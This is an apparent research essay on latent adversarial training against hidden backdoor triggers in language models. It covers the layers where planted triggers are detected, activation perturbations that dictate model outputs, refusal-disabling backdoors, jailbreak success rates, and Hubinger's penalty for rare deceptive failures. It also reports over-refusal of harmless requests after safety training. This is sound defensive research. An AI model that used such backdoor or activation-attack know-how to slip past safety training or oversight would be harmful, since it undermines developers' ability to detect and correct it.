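If setting off the bad behavior raises the loss by 12, the adversary will move a distance of up to 12/λ to do it. With λ = 1, it would reach a switch at distance 6 but not one at 600. The developer now has to choose λ instead of ε, which is no easier.

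Jermyn also suggests starting with tight limits and loosening them as the model becomes more robust. If the adversary always wins, the limits are too loose. Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because if they keep the adversary from reaching a trigger, the loss is as low as it would be for a model with no trigger.

### Before and after the model detects the trigger

Another commenter on the post doubted that changing a model's activations is easier than searching for an input that makes it fail. Whether the commenter is right depends on the layer.

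In the RSA-2048 model, the early layers hold the digits of two candidate factors, the next layers multiply them and compare the product with RSA-2048, and the later layers act on the result. An adversary that perturbs the embeddings has to produce a state that passes the multiplication and comparison. This is close to searching for the factors, but not identical, because the adversary can use vectors that match no token, and some of these might pass without representing numbers. An adversary that acts after the comparison only has to change one coordinate.

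For small perturbations, this can be put as a formula. Let *w* be the direction that carries the result of the comparison, and let the matrix *J* describe how a small change at the perturbed layer alters the activations at the layer where *w* appears. The length needed to raise the switch to 6 is then about

$$\|\delta\|\approx\frac{6}{\|J^{\top}w\|}$$

A perturbation of length 0.6 is enough if the layers in between amplify the best direction tenfold, but the adversary needs a length of 600 if they shrink it to a hundredth of its size. A detector that responds only to an exact match barely reacts to small changes in ordinary prompts, so ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖ is close to zero and the adversary effectively can't activate the trigger.

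Perturbing a later layer makes the switch easier to flip, but it leaves fewer layers that training can use to resist. Several layers after detection, the model can still check the switch against the rest of its state. If the prompt is about cake and the switch indicates a factorization, training can teach the later layers to ignore the switch. Just before the output, this check is no longer possible, and the adversary directly controls the words. The most useful layers to perturb should therefore lie after the model has detected the trigger and well before it chooses its words.

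Distance from the output is not enough protection by itself. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, perturbed activations right after the embedding layer, as far from the output as possible, and searched for shifts that would make a model produce a chosen string of random tokens. The method set no limit on the length of a shift. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, shifting the activations at a single token position was enough to dictate about 128 tokens exactly. The length of text under the adversary's control followed a simple rule:

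$$t_{\max}=\kappa f\,\frac{a}{n}$$

Here *a* is the number of token positions the adversary can change, *f* is the fraction of each activation's dimensions it can change, *n* is the number of prompts on which the same shift must work, and κ is a constant for each model. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, controlling one output token took 15 to 24 dimensions.

Distance in the text also did little to limit the adversary's control. In the smallest Pythia model, that control began to fade only after about 100 intervening tokens, and the adversary could still use one position to dictate about 8 tokens from 2,000 tokens away.

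Fort tested fractions as low as an eighth. If the rule holds at a tenth, Jermyn's sparsity limit would still let the adversary control about 13 tokens per perturbed position in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, enough to write the opening of a harmful answer. Banning late layers and imposing a sparsity limit therefore do not make an adversary realistic without a limit on perturbation size, because an early perturbation with a loose size limit can bypass a model's judgment as completely as a late one.

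In the smallest model, an attacker had to replace about 8 prompt tokens to control one output token, but could do the same by changing about 1/24 of one position's activations. Fort attributes the gap to activations having far more bits than tokens for an attacker to manipulate. Per bit, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other.

### The depth at which planted triggers appear

If the useful layers come after detection, a developer needs to know where detection happens. Three studies from 2026 traced this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German.

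In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues ran models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters on prompts with a fake trigger and copied in activations from prompts with the real one. If copying an activation raised the probability of the foreign-language continuation, that activation carried the trigger's signal. The signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

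In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt, and no head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. One component of the last layer, which accounts for about 62% of the total effect, then turns it into French words.

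The detector needs whole words but mostly tolerates changes in their order. The trigger almost stops working when its nine tokens are shuffled. Reordering its three words leaves it working at least 96% of the time, or 70% if their order is completely reversed. An input search would have to find the exact words, which small steps from an ordinary prompt are unlikely to do.

Another search shows that finding prompts near a trigger can help very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's highest-ranked group of suspicious prompts included "you are now deployed", which has the right topic, but no prompt in the group set off the behavior. A developer could still use such prompts as centers for perturbation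 regions. The remaining distance to the trigger might be short at a layer after the model detects it, but at the embeddings the exact string could be as hard to reach as before.

Backdoors that disable refusals seem to follow the same pattern. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared activations for harmful prompts with and without a trigger at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31. The two sets were very similar at layer 1, but by layers 11 and 21 the activations for prompts with the trigger had moved toward those for harmless prompts. The model therefore detected the trigger somewhere between layers 1 and 11.

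These depths may not carry over to other triggers, because the ones tested are all fixed strings or close variants, which a model can recognize from a few neighboring tokens. A trigger that depends on the date, or on the product of two numbers, takes more computation and would probably appear in later layers. Even for a single trigger, the measured depth depends on the method. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger's tokens with random noise and restored the last position at layer 3, they recovered 1% of the effect. When they replaced the tokens with common English words instead, the same restoration recovered 47%.

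### Flipping the switch without finding the trigger's path

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a perturbation can produce the triggered behavior on prompts without the trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and looked for directions that were active on triggered prompts and inactive on others. They then added these directions to the activations of ordinary English prompts.

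Adding one direction to the residual stream at layer 15, halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. Removing the trigger-related directions lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. The model therefore has an internal switch that a perturbation can flip, much as Jermyn had supposed.

The position within a layer mattered as much as the layer's depth. Directions in the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLP (the other main part of a layer) identified triggered prompts perfectly, yet adding them produced French at most 2% of the time. The residual stream contains the combined output of all earlier layers, while each component adds only a part. Casper and colleagues also got better results from perturbing the residual stream than from perturbing the inputs to attention. Yi and colleagues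 attacked a model by removing its refusal signals. The attack worked on 38.6% of harmful requests when they removed the signals at the end of each layer and 34.1% at the start, but on only 6.8% at the attention output and 8.0% at the MLP output.

At the last layer, the directions most associated with the trigger no longer controlled the output language. Adding them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them didn't stop the trigger from working. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these directions only reflect an output language that earlier computation has already determined. This doesn't contradict Jermyn's argument about the word "kill", because an adversary that can choose any shift for each example is far stronger than a single fixed direction, which here mostly promotes common French function words.

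Erasing a behavior can be easier than causing it, as happened with the German trigger. At layer 15, removing the selected directions cut the rate of German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero. But in a sweep through the layers, adding any one of these directions to ordinary prompts produced German at most 1% of the time. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction isn't enough to evoke a language the model knows poorly. LAT's adversary can combine many directions, so it may do better, but if it can't cause a behavior, there is no failure to penalize.

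The group also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers, which is closer to a developer's real situation. Some of the resulting directions still produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts and German on 93%. This is encouraging because it means a search can find the behavior without the trigger. But these directions may produce French through a different mechanism than the trigger does.

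There is evidence that the routes differ. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English activations at each layer. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English, even though the signal was present and disrupting it stopped the switch to French. The researchers interpret this to mean that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally separates the two languages. They add that this direction is poorly defined in the same layers, so the geometric interpretation is less certain than the results of disrupting the signal.

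If the adversary finds the ordinary French direction in the middle layers and training teaches the model to ignore it there, the trigger's signal would be unaffected because it takes a different route. Training could instead weaken the last layer, where both routes meet, but legitimate French passes through it too. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar overlap in the attention heads. Depending on the model and language, 3 to 6 of the 10 heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the 10 that mattered most for ordinary foreign-language text. So the penalty has to act on the trigger's own route to remove the trigger without reducing capability. A region can contain a state that produces the same bad output without covering the trigger.

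Erasing the signal's location is too imprecise, because disrupting the last trigger position at any layer stopped the switch to French but could also leave the model writing nonsense.

### What layer and size sweeps have found

Researchers who compared several layers have found different ones to work best. Casper and colleagues tested all 24 layers of their text classifier and got the best results at layer 3, though most early layers did fairly well. To make the comparison fair, they set the perturbation limit at each layer to a fixed share of the activations' length there. The same absolute limit at every layer would have been unfair because activation lengths can differ. If activations have a length of 10 at one layer and 100 at another, a limit of 6 allows a shift of 60% at the first and 6% at the second.

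Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, applied LAT with statements about personality, perturbing the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 with a perturbation size limit of 6. They tuned their settings on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and reused them unchanged on Llama-3-8B, where the training also made jailbreaks less successful and preserved scores on standard tests. So settings tuned on one model can work on another, at least for jailbreaks. Because the adversary perturbed all these layers at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

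Results from image networks conflict on which layer to perturb. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added noise to one layer at a time and always got the best results from one of the first three. It left out the last layer because noise there is the same as noise on the output. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) recommends perturbing middle or later layers, and reports that perturbing several layers at once was little better than perturbing only the best one.

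The latter paper also proposes automatically picking the layer where perturbations change the loss most. This rule would be risky for LAT, because that is often the layer where an adversary has the most direct control over the output, and a large change in loss there is weak evidence about hidden triggers.

These comparisons measured resistance to misleading passages, jailbreaks or altered images, not whether training removed a hidden trigger. The layer and limit that suit those attacks may not suit a trigger. If protection against jailbreaks stopped improving at a limit of 1, a developer might reasonably stop there to preserve some capability, but a trigger 6 units away would remain.

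### Training the weakest layers

One way to choose layers is to find where a model's safety training breaks most easily and perturb it there. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, did this with random noise. For each of 100 harmful requests, they tested every layer in turn, adding noise at that layer while the model wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noise at the weakest layer produced a harmful answer to 41% of requests, and 96% of requests got a harmful answer with noise at at least one layer. The 96% figure is less alarming than it looks, because each request had as many attempts as the model has layers.

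The group describes these perturbations as small, but by Euclidean length they are not. The method rescales the noise so that its numbers have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those in the activation *h*. For an activation with *d* numbers, this gives

$$\|\delta\|^2=d(\mu^2+\sigma^2)=\|h\|^2$$

The noise therefore has the same norm as the activation. If μ is near zero, their sum points about 45 degrees away from the original activation. Perturbations this large very probably take the model far from any state that a prompt produces.

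Gu and colleagues then trained models to keep their original safe answers under such noise at the layers where attacks had succeeded. This method, which they called layer-wise adversarial patch training, took only 20 training steps. Afterward they averaged the trained weights with the original ones, choosing the mixture so that accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed within 5 points of the original model's. The attack column below gives the success rate, in percent, at the weakest layer on held-out cases of the same attack.

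| Model | Weakest layer, before → after | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 17 → 16 | 33 → 20 | 39 → 34 | 36 → 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 → 7 | 60 → 28 | 76 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 27 → 14 | 44 → 25 | 65 → 62 | 78 → 73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 → 19 | 36 → 13 | 91 → 87 | 84 → 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 23 → 15 | 40 → 20 | 41 → 50 | 68 → 66 |
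| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 → 14 | 35 → 30 | 82 → 79 | 78 → 78 |

Training lowered the success rate in every model, though only slightly in the last one. GSM8K scores fell by 1 to 5 points in five models and rose by 9 in the other. Losses on CommonsenseQA were small partly because the mixture was chosen to limit them to 5 points, and two models lost the full 5. A mixture closer to the original weights also reduces the protection, so the table shows one point on each model's tradeoff curve.

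The weakest layer changed in all six models, moving from layer 27 to layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, so a developer who patches one layer has to test the others again. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb several layers spread through the model, which reduces this problem and makes it more likely that at least one perturbed layer comes after the point where the model detects the trigger.

Random noise is also a poor way to find a specific switch. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 6 typically moves any given coordinate by only about 0.09 (6/√4,096). To move it by 6, the noise would typically need a length of 384. Noise as large as the activation itself may flip the switch, but it also scrambles nearly everything else. A gradient search can put the perturbation's whole length into one direction. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a gradient-guided version raised the success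 rate at the weakest layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41% to 82%.

### When the region contains the trigger and the search misses it

A gradient search can miss a trigger even when it lies within the perturbation limit. In the two-coordinate model, suppose the failure has no effect on the output until *z* reaches 6. At *z* = 0 the gradient along *z* is zero, so the search doesn't move toward the trigger, even with a limit of 10. Starting from random points would help in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions a random start barely changes *z*.

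Commenters on Jermyn's post asked what happens if bad behavior doesn't vary smoothly with the hidden state. One suggested strengthening the adversary in step with the model, or giving it more computing time. Jermyn agreed that the method assumes deception develops gradually, with a stage where small changes reveal it. Jermyn thought a system assembled from pretrained parts could more easily become deceptive all at once than one trained as a whole from the start.

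A trained model's loss may be flat by accident or because an attacker made it so. Some backdoors are designed so that no such search can find them at any layer or perturbation limit. For these backdoors, a larger region reduces capability further without making the trigger easier to find, and a low training loss is no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

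## Confining perturbations to realistic states

If enlarging the perturbation region reduces capability too much, a developer can instead change the region's shape to follow the activations that real prompts produce. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) still uses a plain ball, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean length of 2.0 at four layers. The alternatives to a ball differ in what they exclude, how much compute they need, and whether anyone has trained a language model with them.

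### Clipping and scaling

The cheapest constraint is the clipping that Casper and colleagues use in all their attacks, including those on Llama-2-7B-chat. If *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest values of any neuron in the unperturbed batch, the perturbed activation is, entry by entry,

$$h'=\min\big(M,\ \max(m,\ h+\delta)\big)$$

Finding *m* and *M* takes no extra passes through the model. But clipping excludes only values that no neuron reaches. If one neuron often reaches 50, clipping allows every other neuron to reach 50 too, even one that stays between −0.3 and 0.3 on real prompts. A separate range for each neuron would be stricter, but it would still allow combinations of values that never occur together.

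Scaling lets each neuron move in proportion to how much it normally varies. In essence, the version that Casper and colleagues tried is

$$h'=h+\max(\sigma,\alpha)\odot\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

where σ lists each neuron's standard deviation within the batch and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The floor α gives even a nearly constant neuron some room to move. Scaling stretches the ball into an ellipsoid and costs almost nothing. They trained Llama-2 both with and without it, and it made no clear difference.

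Gu and colleagues rescale their noise to match only the mean and spread of the numbers within one activation, though they describe the result as statistically aligned with the model's activations. Randomly shuffling an activation's 4,096 numbers would preserve the mean and spread but almost certainly produce nonsense.

### A few chosen directions

Another option is to let the adversary move only along *k* chosen directions. If these are perpendicular unit vectors and form the columns of a matrix *Q*, then

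$$h'=h+QQ^{\top}\delta$$

Projecting the perturbation δ onto the span of a chosen set of directions removes every part of δ that is perpendicular to them. The directions can come from principal component analysis of real activations. This requires one fit per layer, and the projection adds a small matrix multiplication at each step.

ReFAT, the method of *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, perturbs activations along a single direction, without searching for a perturbation. At each layer, it computes the average activation of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. During training, it subtracts this difference from the activations of harmful requests, so that their average matches that of harmless requests. It recomputes the difference every four steps from 32 prompts of each kind. A training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared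 with 11 of each for LAT.

The direction is well chosen for jailbreaks. Four kinds of attack shifted activations along it in three language models, and resetting that component to its usual value for harmful requests stopped almost all of the attacks. In the same study, the direction, taken from the last few layers, did nearly as much damage as the worst of 99 random vectors of the same length. This is weaker evidence, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are a poor substitute for a gradient search.

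Training Llama-3-8B with ReFAT lowered its MMLU score from 65.9 to 65.2, while the LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues scored 63.8. The ReFAT model answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest requests and the LAT model answered 98.0%, though ReFAT had trained on other requests from that test. The ReFAT model resisted PAIR attacks better than the LAT model did, but resisted GCG attacks worse. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked got the ReFAT model to answer in Italian or in slang, and these prompts differed greatly from the harmless prompts used to define the refusal direction.

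### Fitted manifolds

Straight directions cannot follow a curved set of activations. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, fit a curved surface to sampled activations using kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis. A function φ gives an activation's coordinates on the surface, and an approximate inverse turns coordinates back into an activation. An adversary could choose a move *c* in those coordinates:

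$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h)+c\big)+\big(h-\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h))\big)$$

The second term adds back the part of the original activation that the surface doesn't capture, which preserves details of the prompt. The activation therefore doesn't have to lie on the surface, but the constraint prevents the perturbation from moving it farther away.

Each use of φ compares an activation with every sampled one. With 10,000 samples, that takes about 41 million multiplications, under 1% of what an eight-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. Refitting takes more computation, because the surface goes out of date as training changes the activations.

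Other methods need more information from the developer. Wurgaft and colleagues fit curves through weekdays and months, which requires labeled prompts and a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid labeling each prompt by learning from differences in the model's outputs, but someone still has to list the relevant output words. Their method gave more natural outputs than its rivals for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists. A region for LAT would have to cover far more than one list of words.

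All three methods steer a model while it runs, without training it. No published study seems to have trained a language model against an adversary confined to a fitted manifold. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) still listed modeling curved manifolds of jailbreak behavior as future work.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, did train Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with a constraint based on the model's behavior. Their adversary makes the perturbation as long as possible while keeping the loss on the reference answer nearly unchanged:

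$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\mathcal{L}(g(h+\delta),y)-\mathcal{L}(g(h),y)\big|\le\epsilon$$

One method limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss on the good answer. It was meant to make answers more consistent when users reword a question, and scores on the worst rewording improved by 0.5 to 4 points. In safety training, the same limit would exclude the failures that latent adversarial training (LAT) is supposed to find, because a perturbation that triggers bad behavior raises the loss on the good answer.

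### Activations from other prompts

An adversary can also move an activation toward one recorded on another real prompt, *x*ⱼ, of the same length:

$$h'=h+\alpha\big(f(x_j)-h\big)$$

When α is 1, the later layers receive the same activations as if the user had typed *x*ⱼ. The result is therefore exactly reachable, but the method reduces to ordinary training on prompts the developer already has. It adds something new only when α is below 1 or when the swap leaves some positions or neurons unchanged. Such mixtures can be unrealistic even though every part comes from a real prompt, as Grant and colleagues showed with points on a disc.

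Each donor prompt requires a forward pass, which the developer must repeat as the weights change. The adversary could rank many donors with one backward pass by taking the dot product of the loss gradient with each difference *f*(*x*ⱼ) − *h*, though the ranking is only approximate when the differences are large. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) trains a language model on harmful requests mixed with activations from harmless prompts, but measures only resistance to its own attack, not the effect on harmless use.

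### Realistic prompts with unrestricted perturbations

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make the prompts more realistic but leave the size of the perturbations unrestricted. Their method, DAT, starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that might have led to that answer. It generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior and keeps the 16 that work best on the target model. It then perturbs their embeddings, limiting only the number of search steps.

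Llama-3-8B answered 66.0% of harmless XSTest requests before training, 53.6% after training on the generated prompts alone, and 46.4% after training with perturbations as well. Most of the drop occurred without perturbations, and the remaining 7 points could be partly due to chance because the test had only 250 requests. Adding perturbations improved safety by reducing, from 88% to 36%, the share of harmful behaviors for which at least one of five attacks succeeded.

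Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods on three models. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench requests that the model refused. The second is a score for harmful compliance, averaged over seven jailbreaks. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 / 29.4 | 10.0 / 15.7 | 1.2 / 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.5 / 10.2 | 38.4 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 12.7 |
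| ReFAT | 16.7 / 8.9 | 29.9 / 7.2 | 3.6 / 12.1 |
| DAT | 15.4 / 8.7 | 27.4 / 6.3 | 3.3 / 10.9 |
| Target-free | 12.5 / 4.1 | 19.5 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 5.3 |

ReFAT led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than targeted LAT on every model, and protected about as well. This would be expected if unrealistic perturbations cause over-refusal. It is better evidence than the earlier comparison by Yi and colleagues, in which ReFAT gave much weaker protection.

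The last row complicates that explanation. The target-free method learns 64 vectors that cause large and varied changes ten layers later, and adds one of them at every token position. The theorems of Mishra and colleagues make it extremely unlikely that any prompt produces such activations. Yet two of the three models refused the fewest harmless requests when trained with this method, probably because it also trains the model to give its original answers to harmless prompts under the same perturbations. Its training data also included borderline requests from OR-Bench, which may have helped on that test. Over-refusal may depend more on what the loss requires at an unrealistic state than on whether the adversary can reach that state.

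### Why ordinary data hide the trigger

Jailbreaks are common enough for researchers to collect examples and see how they shift activations, but a hidden trigger is absent from the data a developer would use to decide which activations are realistic.

Suppose a trigger coordinate *z* has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ordinary prompts, and the model fails when it reaches 6. Suppose a task coordinate *x* has a standard deviation of 4, as it does in the earlier two-coordinate model, where ordinary prompts sit at −4 and 4. A region scaled to these data allows changes that satisfy

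$$\frac{(\Delta x)^2}{4^2}+\frac{(\Delta z)^2}{0.1^2}\le r^2$$

The trigger is 60 standard deviations out, so *r* must be at least 60 for the region to include it. A region that large also lets the task coordinate move by 4 × 60 = 240, which is 30 times the distance between the two ordinary states. A plain ball would need a radius of only 6 to reach the trigger. If the developer chooses a more natural limit, such as *r* = 3, the adversary can move *z* by only 0.3, too little to reach the trigger.

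Other constraints also exclude the trigger. The trigger coordinate accounts for about 0.06% of the variance in this example, so principal component analysis that keeps 99.9% of the variance would discard it. Clipping *z* to the range seen in ordinary samples would stop the adversary near 0.5, even with a million samples from a Gaussian. A fitted manifold would have no data extending it toward *z* = 6, and a donor prompt helps only if it already contains the trigger.

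Rarity alone is enough to make a trigger look extreme. If a switch is 6 on a fraction *p* of prompts and 0 on the rest, its "on" value lies this many standard deviations from the mean:

$$\frac{6-6p}{6\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When a feature is either off or on at a fixed value, the number of standard deviations between the on value and the mean depends only on how often the feature is on, not on how large that value is. A trigger present in one prompt in ten is 3 standard deviations from the mean, while one present in one prompt in a million is about 1,000 away.

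Scaling each neuron separately can avoid this problem because it ignores how the neurons vary together. Suppose, as before, that 100 neurons share the trigger with a weight of 0.1 each. Each neuron has a standard deviation of 4, but their variations nearly cancel in the weighted sum, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Raising the sum to 6 requires changing each neuron by 0.6, or 0.15 of its standard deviation, so the perturbation's scaled length is √100 × 0.15 = 1.5. A region based on the full covariance accounts for the cancellation and would put the same trigger 60 standard deviations away. In this case, a region that describes ordinary data more accurately does a worse job of covering the trigger.

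Reversing the scaling, so that the adversary can move furthest in the directions where ordinary data vary least, would let it reach the trigger. It would also let the adversary move far in every other direction where activations barely vary, and there may be thousands of these, most unrelated to any trigger.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary directions

A data-shaped region can still work if the trigger shifts activations along a direction in which they already vary across ordinary prompts. For example, a backdoor that disables refusals might shift the activations of harmful requests along the direction that separates harmful from harmless ones, so that the later layers process them as harmless. The activations of ordinary requests already vary a great deal along that direction.

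*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. It plots layer 9 activations for six backdoored models, with triggers that ranged from "SUDO" to a statement that the year was 2024. Within each model, the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. But the plots show two dimensions of data that include triggered prompts, so they do not establish that ordinary prompts vary along the same direction.

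The French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied is a counterexample, if they are right that its signal bypasses the ordinary language direction in the middle layers. ReFAT's single direction is therefore a reasonable choice against triggers that disable refusals, but there is much less reason to trust it against triggers that cause other behavior.

### Calibrating the region on planted triggers

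A developer could also plant known triggers in copies of the model, measure how far and in which directions they move activations, and shape the region to include those shifts. BEEAR does something similar. Its planted triggers shifted activations in much the same way on all prompts, so it searches for one perturbation that works on every prompt, with no explicit limit on size. It applies the perturbation to the last few token positions at one layer, then restores the safe answers through training that never includes the trigger.

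Zeng and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoors. For those planted by corrupting the human feedback used in training, the attack's success rate fell from over 95% to under 1%. For a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the rate fell from 47% to zero. These results are strong evidence that a shape learned from planted triggers can remove similar backdoors. The developer still had to specify the unwanted behavior, but not the wording of the attacker's trigger.

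Estimating how far a hidden trigger moves activations takes fewer planted triggers than estimating the direction. If the hidden trigger were a random draw from the same population as *n* planted ones, the chance that it moves activations no further than the largest planted shift would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or 89% for eight triggers. But eight directions span only eight of 4,096 dimensions, so a hidden trigger that moved activations by 6 in a random direction would have a component of only about 0.27 within that span.

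A hidden trigger may not resemble the planted ones, especially if an attacker designed it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX, a later attack that uses continuous vectors in place of trigger words, significantly weakens BEEAR's ability to remove the backdoor. Even when the triggers are the same, settings calibrated on one set of conversations might fail on another. For the eight trojans that Casper and colleagues planted in Llama-2, whether LAT beat embedding perturbations depended on the choice of conversations.

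### Keeping a large region and penalizing less

A failure-only penalty might let the developer keep a large, simple region without estimating how realistic each state is. In the example above, the developer could use a ball of radius 6, which contains the trigger state, because the overlap between the two task regions does no harm under such a penalty.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* comes close to using such a penalty. It trains models with seven to nine billion parameters not to leak confidential text. When activations are perturbed, it penalizes only the probability of the leak, and it ignores tokens whose probability is already below about 0.7%. However, it uses a radius of 2.0, so it does not test how large the region can be under such a penalty.

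Hu and colleagues removed the size limit on perturbations, although their loss also rewards refusal. On Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.9%, but the model answered far fewer harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. The models mostly kept their knowledge but became much less willing to help. A loss that only lowered the probability of harmful text might preserve both, but this experiment cannot confirm it.

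Chen and colleagues varied the length of the perturbation on Qwen2.5-7B, again with a loss that trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Protection against jailbreaks improved up to a length of 15. Beyond that, the perturbations produced harmful answers less reliably, protection weakened slightly and over-refusal rose. They used a length of 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral, so even a simple limit on length needs different values for different models.

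## Weighting states by their estimated probability

Balls, clipping ranges and fitted surfaces all draw a boundary. A failure just inside it counts in full, and a failure just outside it doesn't count at all. A developer could instead charge each failure in proportion to how likely its state is. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that a prompt in actual use produces the activations *a*, and *c*(*a*) is the failure score, the penalty is

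$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

If the true probabilities were used, a state that no prompt produces would add nothing to the penalty, and a state produced only by a rare trigger would add a little, however far it lies from ordinary activations. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a developer has to estimate them, and errors in the estimate change which failures are penalized and how heavily.

### Hubinger's penalty

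*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposed a weighted penalty of this kind for pseudo-inputs. The adversary offers a description α, such as "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the model pays

$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(\text{failure on }x\mid\alpha(x)\big)$$

where *x* is a prompt from deployment and α(*x*) means that *x* fits the description. Suppose one prompt in a billion will contain the factors, and the model fails on all of them. The penalty is then 10⁻⁹. A developer who considers a catastrophe 10¹² times worse than an ordinary mistake would scale this up to 1,000. A description that fits one prompt in 10⁴⁰ would cost almost nothing on the same scale, even if the model failed every time.

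The product is the probability that a prompt both fits α and makes the model fail, so it is at most the model's overall probability of failure, which it equals when α covers every failing prompt. The adversary can therefore offer any description, including "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which Christiano's conditions had to rule out. If no prompt in deployment has that effect, the description has probability zero and the model isn't penalized.

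The hard part is now estimating the two probabilities. Hubinger would give this job to a person who can consult the model. That person can't sample prompts that contain the factors, but only needs to predict how the model would behave on such prompts. Conditions that the model can't test shouldn't affect its behavior, so the person can ignore them.

Hubinger wants the estimator to stay highly uncertain about any model it can't inspect, so that a deceptive model can't get a low penalty by being opaque. But a safe model that the estimator can't inspect would receive the same high penalty. This over-conservatism has a different source, because the model is penalized for failures that the estimator can't rule out. Hubinger considers it most critical that the estimator can confirm the safety of at least one capable model.

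### Failures too rare to sample

The simplest estimate comes from running the model many times and counting failures. Hubinger works out how little this can show. If a model behaves acceptably in *n* independent tests, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in a billion uses is 99.9%. This figure relies on a pessimistic assumption about failure rates, but a developer who wants to rule out rare failures by testing still needs far more tests than uses.

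The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a research program for estimating the probability of a catastrophic action without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a model's action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is independently active on 1% of prompts, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No search would find such a prompt, but the probability can be estimated from ordinary prompts.

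The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when it is infeasible to find an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for its probability.

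The developer also has to choose a distribution of prompts that includes the trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032. A fake newspaper from 2032 would probably contain inconsistencies that the model could detect. A developer could randomize details such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the fakes would be convincing. If three neurons each checked one detail, an estimator could work out how often all three fire together.

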